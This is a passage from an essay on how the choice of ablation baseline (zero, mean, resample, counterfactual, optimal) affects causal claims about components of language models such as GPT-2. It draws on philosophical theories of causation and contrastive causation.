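For example, if Y = A × B, then K is 1. When both activations are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the partner, the NIE is 1, the PIE is 0 and the interaction is 1. If both are 0.9 on the partner instead, the NIE is 0.1, the PIE is 0.09 and the interaction is 0.01. Making both differences between the prompts ten times smaller makes the NIE ten times smaller and the interaction a hundred times smaller.

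The result doesn't cover max(A, B), which has a sharp corner where A equals B. When both activations are 0.9 on the partner, the NIE is still 0 and the PIE is 0.1, so a close partner doesn't help noising detect A. The limit applies to GPT-2's functions because they are smooth, but a smooth function can bend almost as sharply as a corner, and K is then so large that the limit is too loose to be useful.

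To see how much interactions matter in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by average NIE and by average PIE, then correlated the two rankings.

| Task and partner prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
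| Greater-than, last two digits of a year changed to 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, last two digits of a year changed to 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the distance between the two prompts, since the rankings agree best when the prompts are most alike. The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the most informative comparison because only the partner prompt differs between them.

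Symmetry could also explain part of the difference. When the partner swaps the names, it is itself an ordinary IOI prompt whose partner is the original. Exchanging the two prompts' roles turns the denoising run into the noising run and swaps the correct and incorrect names, so the PIE for one prompt equals the NIE for the other. If the data contain both prompts in each pair equally often, a head's average NIE and PIE must agree, even if the interactions on individual prompts are large. Singular-plural pairs can have the same symmetry. A partner with three unrelated names doesn't, since no name in it occurs twice. Comparing NIE and PIE on individual prompts would help separate the two explanations.

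### The IOI heads again

When the partner prompt uses unrelated names, the choice between noising and denoising changes which IOI heads look important. The table gives average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 pairs of prompts. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. The induction and duplicate-token heads help detect the repeated name.

| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | INT | NIE (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
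| 9.9 | name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.48 | −0.37 | 0.11 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.02 | +1.06 | 1.08 |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.00 | +0.54 | 0.54 |

Head 9.6 appears helpful under denoising and harmful under noising. Head 9.9 ranks first of 144 heads under denoising but twelfth under noising. The induction head has almost no effect under denoising, because information about a repeated name is little use when the rest of the network is processing three different names.

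A head's interaction shows that its effect depends on the background, but not which other components are responsible, so a negative interaction doesn't establish that other heads can take over. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this by ablating the three name movers together and measuring the backup heads again. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had negative interactions, but their effects changed by at most 0.02. The effect of another backup head, 10.2, grew from 0.05 to 0.31, although its interaction had been small. Head 11.2 went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

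The dependence is even clearer for groups of heads. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Whether the other 118 heads help or harm the task depends on the circuit. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated.

Interactions between components can also persist across baselines. In the greater-than task, mean-ablating the layer 1 MLP block of GPT-2 small lowered performance by 0.374, and mean-ablating the layer 2 block lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. When activations from each prompt's own partner replaced the mean, the excess was 0.194. Under either baseline, each block partly compensates for the loss of the other, so single ablations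 underestimate their joint importance.

### What a close contrast leaves out

When the network is smooth, a partner prompt close to the original keeps interactions small, so the result depends less on whether the researcher uses noising or denoising. But it also measures the effect of a narrower change. Swapping the two names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so the partner preserves much of what the repetition-detecting heads respond to. With a partner containing three unrelated names, induction head 5.5 ranks second of 144 by NIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that with swapped names it drops out of the top 26, along with the circuit's three other induction heads.

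Small interactions alone are not enough reason to choose a baseline, because replacing a component with its own activation makes both the interaction and the effect zero.

Zero and mean ablation also provide no partner run in which to restore the component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no single prompt produces the mean activations in the original IOI study, so the PIE and interaction are undefined there. A researcher could create a partner run by setting every other component to its mean, but that would be another choice of background.

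Researchers make this choice whenever they test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, because the baseline then supplies the background for the components that remain. In the max example, suppose the circuit contains only A. Replacing B with 0 gives A an effect of 1, while replacing it with an activation of 1 from another prompt gives A an effect of 0. This helps explain why baselines disagree most when researchers keep a small part of a network and replace the rest.

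## Is there one correct way for a component to be absent?

People usually make causal claims without choosing a baseline. To check whether hemlock killed Socrates, they ask whether he would have died if he hadn't drunk it, and don't first specify what he would have drunk instead. If "the component did not act" had an equally clear meaning, researchers would know what value to put in the component's place.

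### What happens when an event does not occur?

The philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on this kind of check. In the theory's simplest form, event c caused event e if e would not have occurred without c. To decide what would have happened without c, we imagine a world where c doesn't occur but that otherwise differs from ours as little as possible.

In *Causation as Influence* (2000), Lewis points out that the smallest change that prevents an event is to replace it with an almost identical one. If Socrates had drunk slightly less hemlock, the exact event that took place wouldn't have occurred, but he would still have died. By the simple counterfactual test, then, drinking the hemlock didn't kill him. Lewis replies that when we suppose an event didn't happen, we imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history", with nothing like it left behind.

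McDonnell (2016), in *The Non-occurrence of Events*, works out what excision would have to mean. Suppose Suzy throws a heavy red ball at a wine bottle and breaks it. To imagine that the throw didn't happen, we could change it slightly, so that the ball is green, or remove it entirely. We have the same choice for the breaking of the bottle, which gives four possible tests.

| Cause | Effect | Test | Does Suzy's throw pass? |
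|---|---|---|---|
| removed | removed | Without the throw, would every aspect of the breaking be different? | No, the glass would be the same colour. |
| changed | changed | Would any change to the throw change the breaking? | No, a green ball would break the bottle in the same way. |
| changed | removed | Would any change to the throw alter every aspect of the breaking? | No, for both reasons. |
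| removed | changed | Without the throw, would some aspect of the breaking be different? | Yes. |

Suzy's throw broke the bottle, so only the last test gives the right answer. McDonnell concludes that under a counterfactual theory, we should remove the cause completely and look for any change in the effect.

Taken literally, this test counts far too many events as causes and effects. Everything exerts a little gravity, so almost any earlier event makes some minute difference to how the bottle breaks. Criticizing the idea of removing an event, the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall ask what would be left in its place, and suggest "The Void?" A void where Suzy had been standing would disturb everything around it, and the test would count all of that disturbance as an effect of her throw.

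McDonnell proposes removing only the event's essential features, those that characterise it in a given context. If what matters is that Suzy threw the ball, we imagine her still standing there, perhaps dropping it. Likewise, a change in the effect counts only if it alters an essential feature, such as the smashing. McDonnell leaves open how the context determines which features are essential.

The same question arises for a component. In the earlier example, the activation of 14 for "senators" consisted of a constant 10, plus 3 for the plural and 1 for a person. If both features are essential, removing them leaves 10. If the constant is essential too, removing all three leaves 0. If only the plural matters, the activation should keep the 1 for a person, but it could be 11, which averages over singular and plural, or 8, the value for a singular person. The idea of excision isn't enough to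 choose among these values, so the researcher has to say which features matter, and sometimes also what should replace them.

Removing whole events also allows another kind of case, besides the boulder example, in which one event causes a second and the second causes a third, but the first doesn't cause the third. In a case that McDonnell adapts, potassium salts turn a flame purple and the flame sets the curtains alight, but the salts play no part in the curtains catching fire. Likewise, an early head might determine one feature of a component's activation while the output depends only on a different feature.

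### Trying a range of values

Lewis also offers a remedy that doesn't require excising the cause. On his account, a cause c influences an effect e if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations to c would lead to different alterations of e.

Suppose a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. If either officer had kept silent, the soldiers would still have advanced, so removing one order at a time shows no effect. But the soldiers obey the higher rank, so they would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", whereas a different order from the sergeant would have made no difference. The major's order therefore has much more influence than the sergeant's.

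The corresponding experiment on a network is to set a component to many values and record the output for each. In the example where Y = max(A, B) and both activations are 1, replacing A with any smaller number leaves Y at 1. Raising A to 1.2 raises Y to 1.2, so testing values both above and below 1 reveals an influence of A that ablation towards zero misses.

This approach replaces the choice of one baseline with the choice of a range, and Lewis concedes that "not-too-distant" has no fixed meaning. Suppose a fielder catches a ball in front of a high wall, with a window on the other side. Whether the catch kept the window intact depends on whether we take seriously the possibility that the ball would have cleared the wall, and Lewis says we may or may not be in the mood to do so. A researcher who studies an activation that is always 4 or 6 must similarly judge whether to include 0 in the range.

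### Is zero an absence?

Setting a head's output to zero looks like the best candidate for excision, because the head then adds nothing to the residual stream. Lewis holds that absences are not things of any kind, so it makes no sense for two absences to differ slightly in detail. Replacement values of 0 and 5 do differ in detail, so at most one of them could be an absence in this sense.

But the effect of zero ablation can depend on an arbitrary choice about how to write the network. In the toy example, X is 4 or 6, Y1 = X and Y2 = (X − 5)². Suppose a programmer subtracts 5 inside the component, so that it outputs Z = X − 5, which is −1 or +1, and changes the later steps to Y1 = Z + 5 and Y2 = Z². Y1 and Y2 are the same as before on every input.

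| Version | Component's values | Y1 after zero ablation | Y2 after zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 or 6 | 0 | 25 |
| Rewritten | −1 or +1 | 5 | 0 |

Mean, resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation give the same results in both versions. Zero ablation doesn't, because in the original it also removes the constant 5.

The same thing can happen in a transformer. In Li and Janson's equations, an attention head takes a weighted average of vectors that each include the same constant, called a bias. The weights add up to 1, so the bias passes through unchanged. A programmer could move it out of the head and into a constant that the layer adds afterwards, without changing the network's output on any input. Zeroing the average would remove the bias in the original network but not in the rewritten one.

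One could reply that these are different networks, and that in the original the component does supply the constant. This is right for an engineer who plans to delete the component, since deletion would also remove the constant. It is less convincing for a researcher who wants to know what the network computes, because both versions compute essentially the same thing, yet zero ablation could lead the researcher to describe them differently.

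### Replacing an event with what normally happens

In another group of accounts, the relevant alternative to an event is whatever would normally have happened instead. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe defend such a view in *Cause and Norm* (2009). In one of their examples, a receptionist keeps a supply of pens that administrative assistants may take, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One day an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message.

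Both actions were necessary for the problem to arise. But in an experiment by Knobe and Ben Fraser, people rated the statement that the professor caused the problem 5.2 out of 7 on average, and the same statement about the assistant 2.8. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that people readily imagine a more normal event in place of an abnormal one, but seldom the reverse. On this account, people consider what would have happened if the professor had followed the rule, but don't think about the assistant leaving the pen.

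Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because it directs attention to the things we should try to change. They don't present it as an analysis of causation. Their notion of "normal" also combines what usually happens with what ought to happen, and these can differ. In the example, professors usually took pens even though they weren't supposed to.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, add a ranking of possible situations, from more to less normal, to a structural causal model. Their reason, which matters for networks, is that people can judge causation differently in two cases with the same equations. The story of a bodyguard who puts an antidote into unpoisoned coffee has exactly the same equations as the story of a forest fire that either lightning or a match would have started. Yet most people call the lightning a cause of the fire but don't call the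 antidote a cause of the drinker's survival, so something other than the equations must explain the difference.

A neural network's weights determine its equations, so by the same reasoning they don't determine what is normal for it. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this kind of consequence. They hold that the equations are objective once the variables are chosen, but that defaults can depend on context, though people can still argue for or against them. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, disputes the arguments for adding a ranking of normality at all.

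Halpern and Hitchcock mention several possible sources of defaults, and it is worth trying them on a network:

- **The system's state at the start.** A transformer's components have no activations before the run begins, so there is no starting value to restore.
- **What the system does if nothing disturbs it.** In physics, an undisturbed body keeps moving at the same velocity. An undisturbed component produces its ordinary activation, A(x), and replacing A(x) with itself has no effect.
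- **What usually happens.** This favours an average or a common value, but the answer depends on which inputs we count.
- **How a part is supposed to work.** A heart has a recognisable function. Nobody designed a particular attention head to do a particular job, and its function is often what the researcher is trying to discover.

*Causes as Deviations from the Normal* (Statham, 2020) describes a different use of defaults by the philosopher Peter Menzies. Menzies first sets the whole system to its default values, then changes one variable to its actual value. If the effect changes from its default to its actual value, the variable made a difference.

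Menzies's test resembles denoising, with the default state as the partner run. If A and B are 0 by default and 1 on the current run, the test therefore detects A's contribution when Y is max(A, B) but misses it when Y is min(A, B). The test also needs a default for every variable in the system, not only for the component under study.

### Components that are usually silent

Some components seem to have a natural default. Philosophers often illustrate causation with diagrams of simple neurons that either fire or don't, and *Causation, Production, and Dependence* treats 0, not firing, as the default. Mueller observes that researchers generally don't consider zero ablation principled, but makes an exception for units whose default is 0, such as the features (often called latents) in a sparse autoencoder. These are usually zero and become positive only on certain inputs.

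Suppose a latent is 0 on 99% of ordinary text and 8 on the other 1%. On an input where it is 8, zero ablation lowers it to 0, mean ablation lowers it to 0.08, and a random draw gives 0 about 99 times in 100. The baselines nearly agree, and 0 is a value the latent actually takes. One could rewrite the network so that this latent was usually 5, but its resting value would still be identifiable as the one it has on most text.

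Now suppose the latent is active whenever a name is about to come next, so that it is 8 on every IOI prompt. If the reference set comes from those prompts, mean and resample ablation both replace 8 with 8 and have no effect, while zero ablation still lowers the activation by 8. The latent's normal value is 0 for text in general but 8 for IOI prompts. A similar ambiguity arises in the study of causal judgments, where, as Halpern and Hitchcock note, psychologists have asked whether people compare an action with what the person acting usually does or with what the wider population does.

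A network can also acquire a default through training. Dropout is a training method that sets randomly chosen parts of a network to zero, so later components can learn to treat a zero as a sign that no information is available. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation would then accurately measure the loss of a component's information. But they warn that dropout also tends to make a network spread the same function over many components, since any one of them might be missing, and this makes it harder to find out which parts of the network do what. Retraining an existing network with dropout doesn't help explain the original network either, because retraining changes it.

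### Losing information and receiving false information

Absence can also mean removing information instead of an event. Andreas and Günther (2022), for example, analyse causation by removing information from a causal model. Li and Janson want an ablation that comes close to this, with a replacement value that removes the information and does as little else as possible.

They ask how well the network could have performed without the component. Replacing an activation can lower performance in two ways. It can delete information about the input that the network needs, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Sometimes the false information makes the network treat the input as a different one. At other times it conflicts with what the other components represent and puts the network in a state that did not occur in training.

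Suppose a classifier has only two possible inputs. It answers "cat" with certainty for one and "dog" with certainty for the other, and it relies entirely on component A to tell them apart. If A's information were missing, a sensible response would be to give each answer a probability of 0.5. The loss, usually measured as the KL divergence from the original answer, would then be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead copies A's activation from the cat input into a run on the dog input, the network answers "cat" with certainty and the loss is infinite, because the network has received wrong information as well as losing the correct information.

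This distinction differs from the earlier one between natural and unnatural activations, because an activation copied from a real run can give the network very misleading information, as in the classifier, while some unnatural activations do no harm. Li and Janson also point out that a neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Overwriting one neuron therefore nearly always creates an unfamiliar combination of values, whatever the baseline, so a rule against such combinations would forbid almost every ablation.

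If two total ablations both remove all of a component's information about the input, but one does more damage, Li and Janson attribute the extra damage to spoofing. To measure deletion alone, they choose the replacement that does the least damage.

### Why no total ablation does less damage

The proof is short. Let g(a) be the average loss when the researcher replaces A with the constant a on every input x:

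g(a) = E[L(M(x; do(A = a)), M(x))].

Optimal ablation uses a constant a* that minimizes g. Any other total ablation uses a constant or draws a value at random, independently of x. Because the draw is independent, the average loss when the drawn value is a is still g(a). The overall loss is therefore an average of values of g, so it can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*).

This argument requires independence, because a counterfactual ablation can use a different value for each input and so could do less damage than any constant.

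The earlier figures for the median head or MLP block come from Li and Janson's comparison of six baselines on the IOI task. In their counterfactual ablation, the partner prompt contains distinct, randomly chosen names. "Counterfactual mean" is the average activation over such prompts. The loss gap is how much an ablation increases the loss.

| Baseline | Optimal ablation's loss gap as a share of this baseline's (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
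|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

The proof guarantees that the shares for zero, mean and resample ablation can't exceed 100% if the search finds the best constant, but it doesn't determine how small they will be. On Li and Janson's interpretation, about two-thirds of the damage that mean ablation does to a typical component is spoofing.

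They think counterfactual ablation is probably the best of the earlier ways to measure deletion when a good partner exists, so they count the correlation of 0.907 in favour of optimal ablation. But that correlation is evidence of agreement with only one kind of partner. As the last section described, the circuit's induction heads appear much less important when the partner swaps the two names than when it uses unrelated names. No single ranking could agree closely with both results for those heads.

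### What the toy example shows

We can check the argument on the toy example. The table gives the average squared error that each baseline causes in Y1, in Y2 and in the two together.

| Output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 | 26 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Y2 | 576 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 or 6 |
| Both | 602 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | about 4.29 or 5.71 |

For Y1 the best constant is the mean. Li and Janson show that this holds whenever the loss is squared error and the rest of the network responds linearly to the component. They therefore see optimal ablation as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear networks, where the mean can be an arbitrarily bad substitute.

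Replacing X with the constant 4 or the constant 6 does no damage to Y2, and resample ablation does equally well because it always uses one of them. Li and Janson say that optimal ablation gives "the *unique* answer" to their question. Their proof establishes that the smallest loss gap is unique (here it is 0), but not that only one replacement achieves it. The choice between 4 and 6 makes no difference to Y2, but it fixes Y1 at 4 or at 6, so a researcher who ablated X to study Y2 and then looked at Y1 would get a result that depended on an arbitrary choice.

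The best constant also changes with the output. If absence were a state of the component, the value that counts as X's absence couldn't be 5 for Y1 and 4 for Y2. Li and Janson's constant is better described as the least damaging uninformative replacement for a particular task.

### What the answer depends on

Even for one task, the result depends on what the loss compares. Li and Janson measure how far the ablated network's output is from the original output. They also discuss comparing it with the correct answer, which can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the correct answer is always 10 and the network outputs 10 + A, where A is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest. Replacing A with 0 changes every output by 1, so A matters for reproducing the original outputs. But it also makes every output correct, so the network is more accurate without A.

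They prefer to compare with the original output, partly because a circuit could otherwise score better than the whole network by leaving out components that harm performance on the task. That is a good reason if the aim is to explain the network, including its mistakes. An engineer who wants to improve the network would make the other comparison.

The best constant can also depend on the background state. Suppose A and B are both 1 on half of all inputs and both 0 on the other half, and Y = max(A, B). If B is intact, replacing A with 0 causes no error. If the researcher has already replaced B with 0, the best constant for A is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every input. Li and Janson face this problem when they search for circuits, because the best constants depend on which circuit they are testing. This makes some search methods impractical with optimal ablation, so Li and Janson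 use others that adjust the circuit and the constants together.

A deeper objection is that optimal ablation may not delete the component. The latent discussed earlier is 8 on every IOI prompt, so the best constant is 8, and optimal ablation has no effect and assigns the latent zero importance for the task. Zero ablation might ruin the network's performance, and Li and Janson would have to attribute all of that damage to spoofing, because a latent that never varies carries no information about which prompt the network is processing. But the latent may contribute by supplying an 8 on every prompt, and in their method the replacement constant supplies it instead. That is reasonable for studying which information the network uses to tell inputs apart, but it would be odd to describe the result as the network without the component.

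### Choosing the value by its results

Because the constants are chosen for their effects on the output, they can also help the network more than a neutral replacement would. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, Li and Janson achieved a loss gap under optimal ablation that was 32% lower than the best they found under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation.

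Li and Janson also compared the original, hand-built IOI circuit with the best circuits of about the same size or smaller that an automatic search found. The search's circuits had loss gaps 84–85% lower than the hand-built one under the other baselines, but only 29% lower under optimal ablation. They conclude that the hand-built circuit was close to the best possible for its size and that spoofing had made it look worse.

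The constants could also explain part of that result by compensating for something the circuit lacks. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the network didn't previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. Mueller, however, argues that networks contain a lot of redundancy, which would make such mechanisms more likely. The low loss shows that the circuit can do the task with well-chosen constants, but not that it does the task in the same way inside the intact network.

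Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the search doesn't simply exaggerate every component. They studied how GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, completes sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the words that name the subject lowered this to 12.3%, and replacing them with an optimal constant lowered it to 8.7%. Li and Janson then restored the original activations at the last word, five neighbouring attention layers at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

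| Layers restored | Recovery after noise | Recovery after the optimal constant |
|---|---|---|
| The most important group | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Groups centred on layers 15 to 23, on average | 7.0% | 1.7% |

They fitted the constant to minimise the shortfall after restoration, which biased the figures upward for every group, including the most important one. Yet the method showed almost no recovery for the middle layers. It therefore did more than inflate effects, since it made the unimportant layers look less important than noise did.

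Li and Janson call optimal ablation canonical "in a certain sense", but they say that they have no entirely precise definition of importance, and that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure is the correct one. They avoid this problem by making a narrower claim, that a loss gap close to zero supports the hypothesis that the component provides no relevant information for the task.

They extend the same idea to other hypotheses. For example, to test whether a component only sorts inputs into a few classes, a researcher can allow several constants and use whichever works best on each input. In the toy example, one constant can't reproduce both Y1 and Y2, but two constants, 4 and 6, reproduce them perfectly, as they should for a component that only distinguishes two kinds of input.

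## What does contrastive causation say about a baseline?

If no single value counts as a component's absence, a claim about what the component causes may have to mention the value that replaces it. Contrastive accounts of causation allow for this by including alternatives, as well as events, in the causal relation. The same event can therefore cause an effect relative to one alternative but not another.

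### Alternatives to the effect and to the cause

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used alternatives to the effect in a theory of explanation. In an example from Jonathan Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism*, John's boldness may explain why he kissed Mary rather than just waving goodnight. But it doesn't explain why he kissed Mary rather than Billy. For that, we want to hear about Mary's sense of humour.

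Christopher Hitchcock compares the cause with alternatives to it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003), Jane smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Moderate smoking causes cancer compared with not smoking, but prevents it compared with heavy smoking. Hitchcock denies that moderate smoking has any causal relevance to cancer apart from such comparisons.

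Schaffer combines the two, so that a full causal claim has four places: c rather than c* causes e rather than e*. A rough test of such a claim is whether e* would have followed if c* had happened. For example, suppose a railway switch has three settings. "Local" sends a train slowly to the station, "express" sends it there quickly, and "broken" derails it. Someone sets the switch to local, and the train arrives slowly.

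| Local rather than … | caused the train to arrive slowly rather than … | True? |
|---|---|---|
| express | arrive quickly | yes |
| express | derail | no |
| broken | derail | yes |
| broken | arrive quickly | no |

Setting the switch to "local" caused the train to reach the station if the alternative was "broken", but not if the alternative was "express".

One argument for giving both causes and effects alternatives comes from chains of causes. If one domino knocks over a second and the second knocks over a third, the fall of the second domino is an effect in the first step and a cause in the next. If only causes or only effects had alternatives, that fall would have alternatives in one step but not in the other, so the two steps wouldn't form a chain.

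### The puzzles that contrasts are meant to solve

Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, list five puzzles that Schaffer hopes to solve with contrasts. One is how an absence can cause anything, as when flowers wilt because a gardener failed to water them. On Schaffer's view, the cause is what the gardener did instead, such as watching television. The phrase "the gardener's failure to water the flowers" refers to that event and specifies watering as the alternative to compare it with.

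Another puzzle is that changing the emphasis in a description can change whether a causal claim is true. Socrates drank hemlock at dusk and died. Drinking *hemlock* made a difference to whether he died, but drinking it at *dusk* didn't, although he drank only once. Schaffer's explanation is that stressing "hemlock" suggests wine as the alternative, while stressing "dusk" suggests dawn.

Contrasts also help explain why people select one cause from many. Forest rangers say that lightning caused a fire and don't mention oxygen. In an example from Hilary Putnam, visitors from Venus might blame the oxygen in the atmosphere. The rangers have no alternative to oxygen in mind, whereas the Venusians compare Earth with a planet without it. The latent from the last section is always 8 on IOI prompts, so for a researcher who looks only at those prompts, it is like the rangers' oxygen.

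Some philosophers think causation relates only a cause and an effect, since ordinary causal claims usually mention nothing else. They can apply the simple counterfactual test to Jane and conclude that smoking caused the cancer, whatever we might compare smoking with. They can also say that "setting the switch to local caused the train to arrive" is always true but sometimes irrelevant. Schaffer replies that when express is the only alternative, people think the claim is false, rather than true but irrelevant.

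Ablation research doesn't have to settle what "cause" means. Even if a component can cause an output without reference to an alternative, the size and direction of its effect depend on what we compare its activation with. Schaffer quotes a similar point from Woodward, who argues that any manipulation changes a cause from one state to some specific alternative.

### An ablation as a contrastive claim

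An ablation carries out Schaffer's test. If replacing a component's activation A(x) with a changes the output M(x), the result supports the claim that

A being A(x) rather than a caused the output to be M(x) rather than M(x; do(A = a)).

The baseline supplies c*. The output measure supplies e*, because a language model produces a score for every word and the measure determines which scores matter. Researchers studying IOI usually use the logit difference to explain why the network favours "Mary" rather than "John". With another measure, they might explain why it favours "Mary" rather than "the".

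Suppose that on the prompt about Mary and John, a head adds 2 to the score of every name and 1 more to the score of "Mary". On other prompts it also adds 2 to every name, but the extra 1 goes to some other name. The reference prompts use so many names that the extra for any one name averages close to 0. If nothing later in the network alters these scores, ablating the head has the following effects.

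| Replacement | Change in "Mary" minus "John" | Change in "Mary" minus "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | −3 |
| Mean | −1 | −1 |
| Partner with the two names swapped | −2 | −1 |

Zero and mean ablation agree when the effect is "Mary" rather than "John", because the 2 that the head adds to every name cancels out. They disagree when the effect is "Mary" rather than "the". Mean ablation and the swapped partner agree when the alternative is "the" and disagree when it is "John". Whether two baselines conflict can therefore depend on the alternative to the effect, so a report that gives only the baseline is incomplete without that alternative.

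In the toy example, X is 4 or 6 and Y2 = (X − 5)². On an input where X is 6, Y2 is 1.

- X being 6 rather than 4 makes no difference to Y2, which would still be 1.
- X being 6 rather than 5 caused Y2 to be 1 rather than 0.
- X being 6 rather than 0 caused Y2 to be 1 rather than 25.

All three statements are true. Weber and De Bal give an example from genetics with the same structure. Guinea pigs with the gene pairs BB and Bb are black, and those with bb are white. For a guinea pig with BB, having BB rather than bb caused it to be black, but having BB rather than Bb did not. It would make no sense to ask which of these statements gives the real effect of BB. In the same way, the −1 from mean ablation, the +24 from zero ablation and the 0 from counterfactual ablation are correct answers to three different questions about X. The effect of X has no numerical value unless we name an alternative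 to X.

### Steps that don't join up

Woodward's definition of an effect already compares two settings of the cause. Contrastive accounts also specify an alternative to the effect, which adds a check on chains of ablations. Suppose a head raises a neuron's activation from 7 to 8, and the network's answer changes only if that activation falls below 3. Mean-ablating the head lowers the activation to 7, so the head affects the neuron. Zero-ablating the neuron changes the answer, so the neuron affects the answer. But mean-ablating the head does not change the answer.

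Both experiments are valid. The first shows why the neuron was at 8 rather than 7, and the second shows the effect of its being at 8 rather than 0. To join the steps, the researcher would have to test the neuron at 7 instead of 0 in the second experiment. As in the domino example, the alternative to the effect in one step must be the alternative to the cause in the next.

The same mismatch explains a case in which potassium salts turn a flame purple and the flame then sets the curtains alight. Adding the salts caused the flame to be purple rather than yellow, but the curtains burned because there was a flame rather than no flame. Schaffer and Cei Maslen both use contrasts to analyse cases like this, in which a cause of an event's cause is not a cause of the event itself.

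Naming c* and e* doesn't fix the background state. Schaffer is also open to a version of the view that lists alternatives for every event under consideration, not only the cause and the effect. In the example where Y = max(A, B), one could then claim that A and B being 1 rather than 0 together caused Y to be 1 rather than 0. A circuit test needs such a list, with an alternative for every component outside the circuit.

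### Blood pressure and the search for a neutral value

The philosopher Paul Humphreys proposed that every cause has an objectively neutral state to compare it with. In a drug trial, for example, the neutral state is a placebo. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, tests the proposal by asking how a dangerously high blood pressure of 180/120 affects someone's chance of surviving the next year.

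If the neutral state is zero, a blood pressure of 180/120 counts as improving the chance of survival, because nobody survives with no blood pressure. If the neutral state is the healthiest level, say 120/80, then 180/120 correctly counts as harmful, but having a blood pressure of 120/80 counts as irrelevant to survival. If the neutral state is the average level in some group, the effect of 180/120 depends on who belongs to the group, and the average member's blood pressure is, almost by definition, not dangerous.

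Zero, optimal and mean ablation have much the same problems. When setting a component to zero ruins the network's performance, almost any ordinary activation looks helpful by comparison. Optimal ablation gives no importance to a component that always has its best value, like the latent that is 8 on every IOI prompt. The result of mean ablation depends on the reference set. Northcott argues in *Causation and contrast classes* (2008) that a neutral level can't remove the need for a choice. Humphreys defines the neutral level as the one at which a property is completely absent, and Northcott objects that this already assumes some alternative to the effect. In the toy example, the best constant for X likewise depended on the output.

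Hitchcock proposes describing the whole relationship between cause and effect instead of looking for a neutral state. For a drug, this is the function that gives the probability of recovery at every dose. "Moderate doses cause recovery" is then a brief way of conveying part of that function, usually that recovery is more likely with a moderate dose than with a placebo. Hitchcock points out that a doctor who knows this function doesn't also need to know which dose is neutral.

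For a component, the corresponding function gives M(x; do(A = a)) for every value of a. An ablation compares two points on this function. In the toy example, the function for Y1 is a straight line and the function for Y2 is a parabola with its lowest point at 5. Each graph shows the result of every possible baseline for that output. Researchers can draw such a graph for a single neuron, but an attention head outputs a list of hundreds of numbers, so for a head they can only explore a few points or lines.

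### When the alternative is a whole distribution

Resample ablation draws from many alternatives, and their effects may differ. Hitchcock discusses the same difficulty with a drug trial example adapted from Humphreys. The probability of recovery is 0.2 with a placebo, 0.4 with a moderate dose and 0.9 with a strong dose. Does a moderate dose promote recovery?

Suppose we compare taking a moderate dose with not taking one, which could mean taking a placebo or a strong dose. If the two alternatives are equally common, the probability of recovery without a moderate dose is 0.55, so the moderate dose seems to hinder recovery. If more than five people take a placebo for every two who take a strong dose, the moderate dose seems to help. Hitchcock finds this absurd, because what a drug does in the body shouldn't depend on how many other people receive a placebo.

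Northcott argues that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases. Let C* be a set of alternatives to the cause and E* a set of alternatives to the effect. A case is uniform if either all the members of C* lead to members of E* or none do. In one of Northcott's examples, a new defence minister causes a larger budget if every other possible minister would have produced a smaller one. It doesn't matter if there are some smaller budgets that no possible minister would have chosen.

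The task in which a model recalls an athlete's sport shows how the condition applies to a network. If the athlete plays football and a researcher replaces all the model's activations with those from a prompt about a baseball or basketball player, the model names that player's sport.

| The original activations, rather than those for another sport, caused the answer "football" rather than … | Baseball prompt | Basketball prompt | Uniform? |
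|---|---|---|---|
| another sport | yes | yes | yes |
| "baseball" | yes | no | no |

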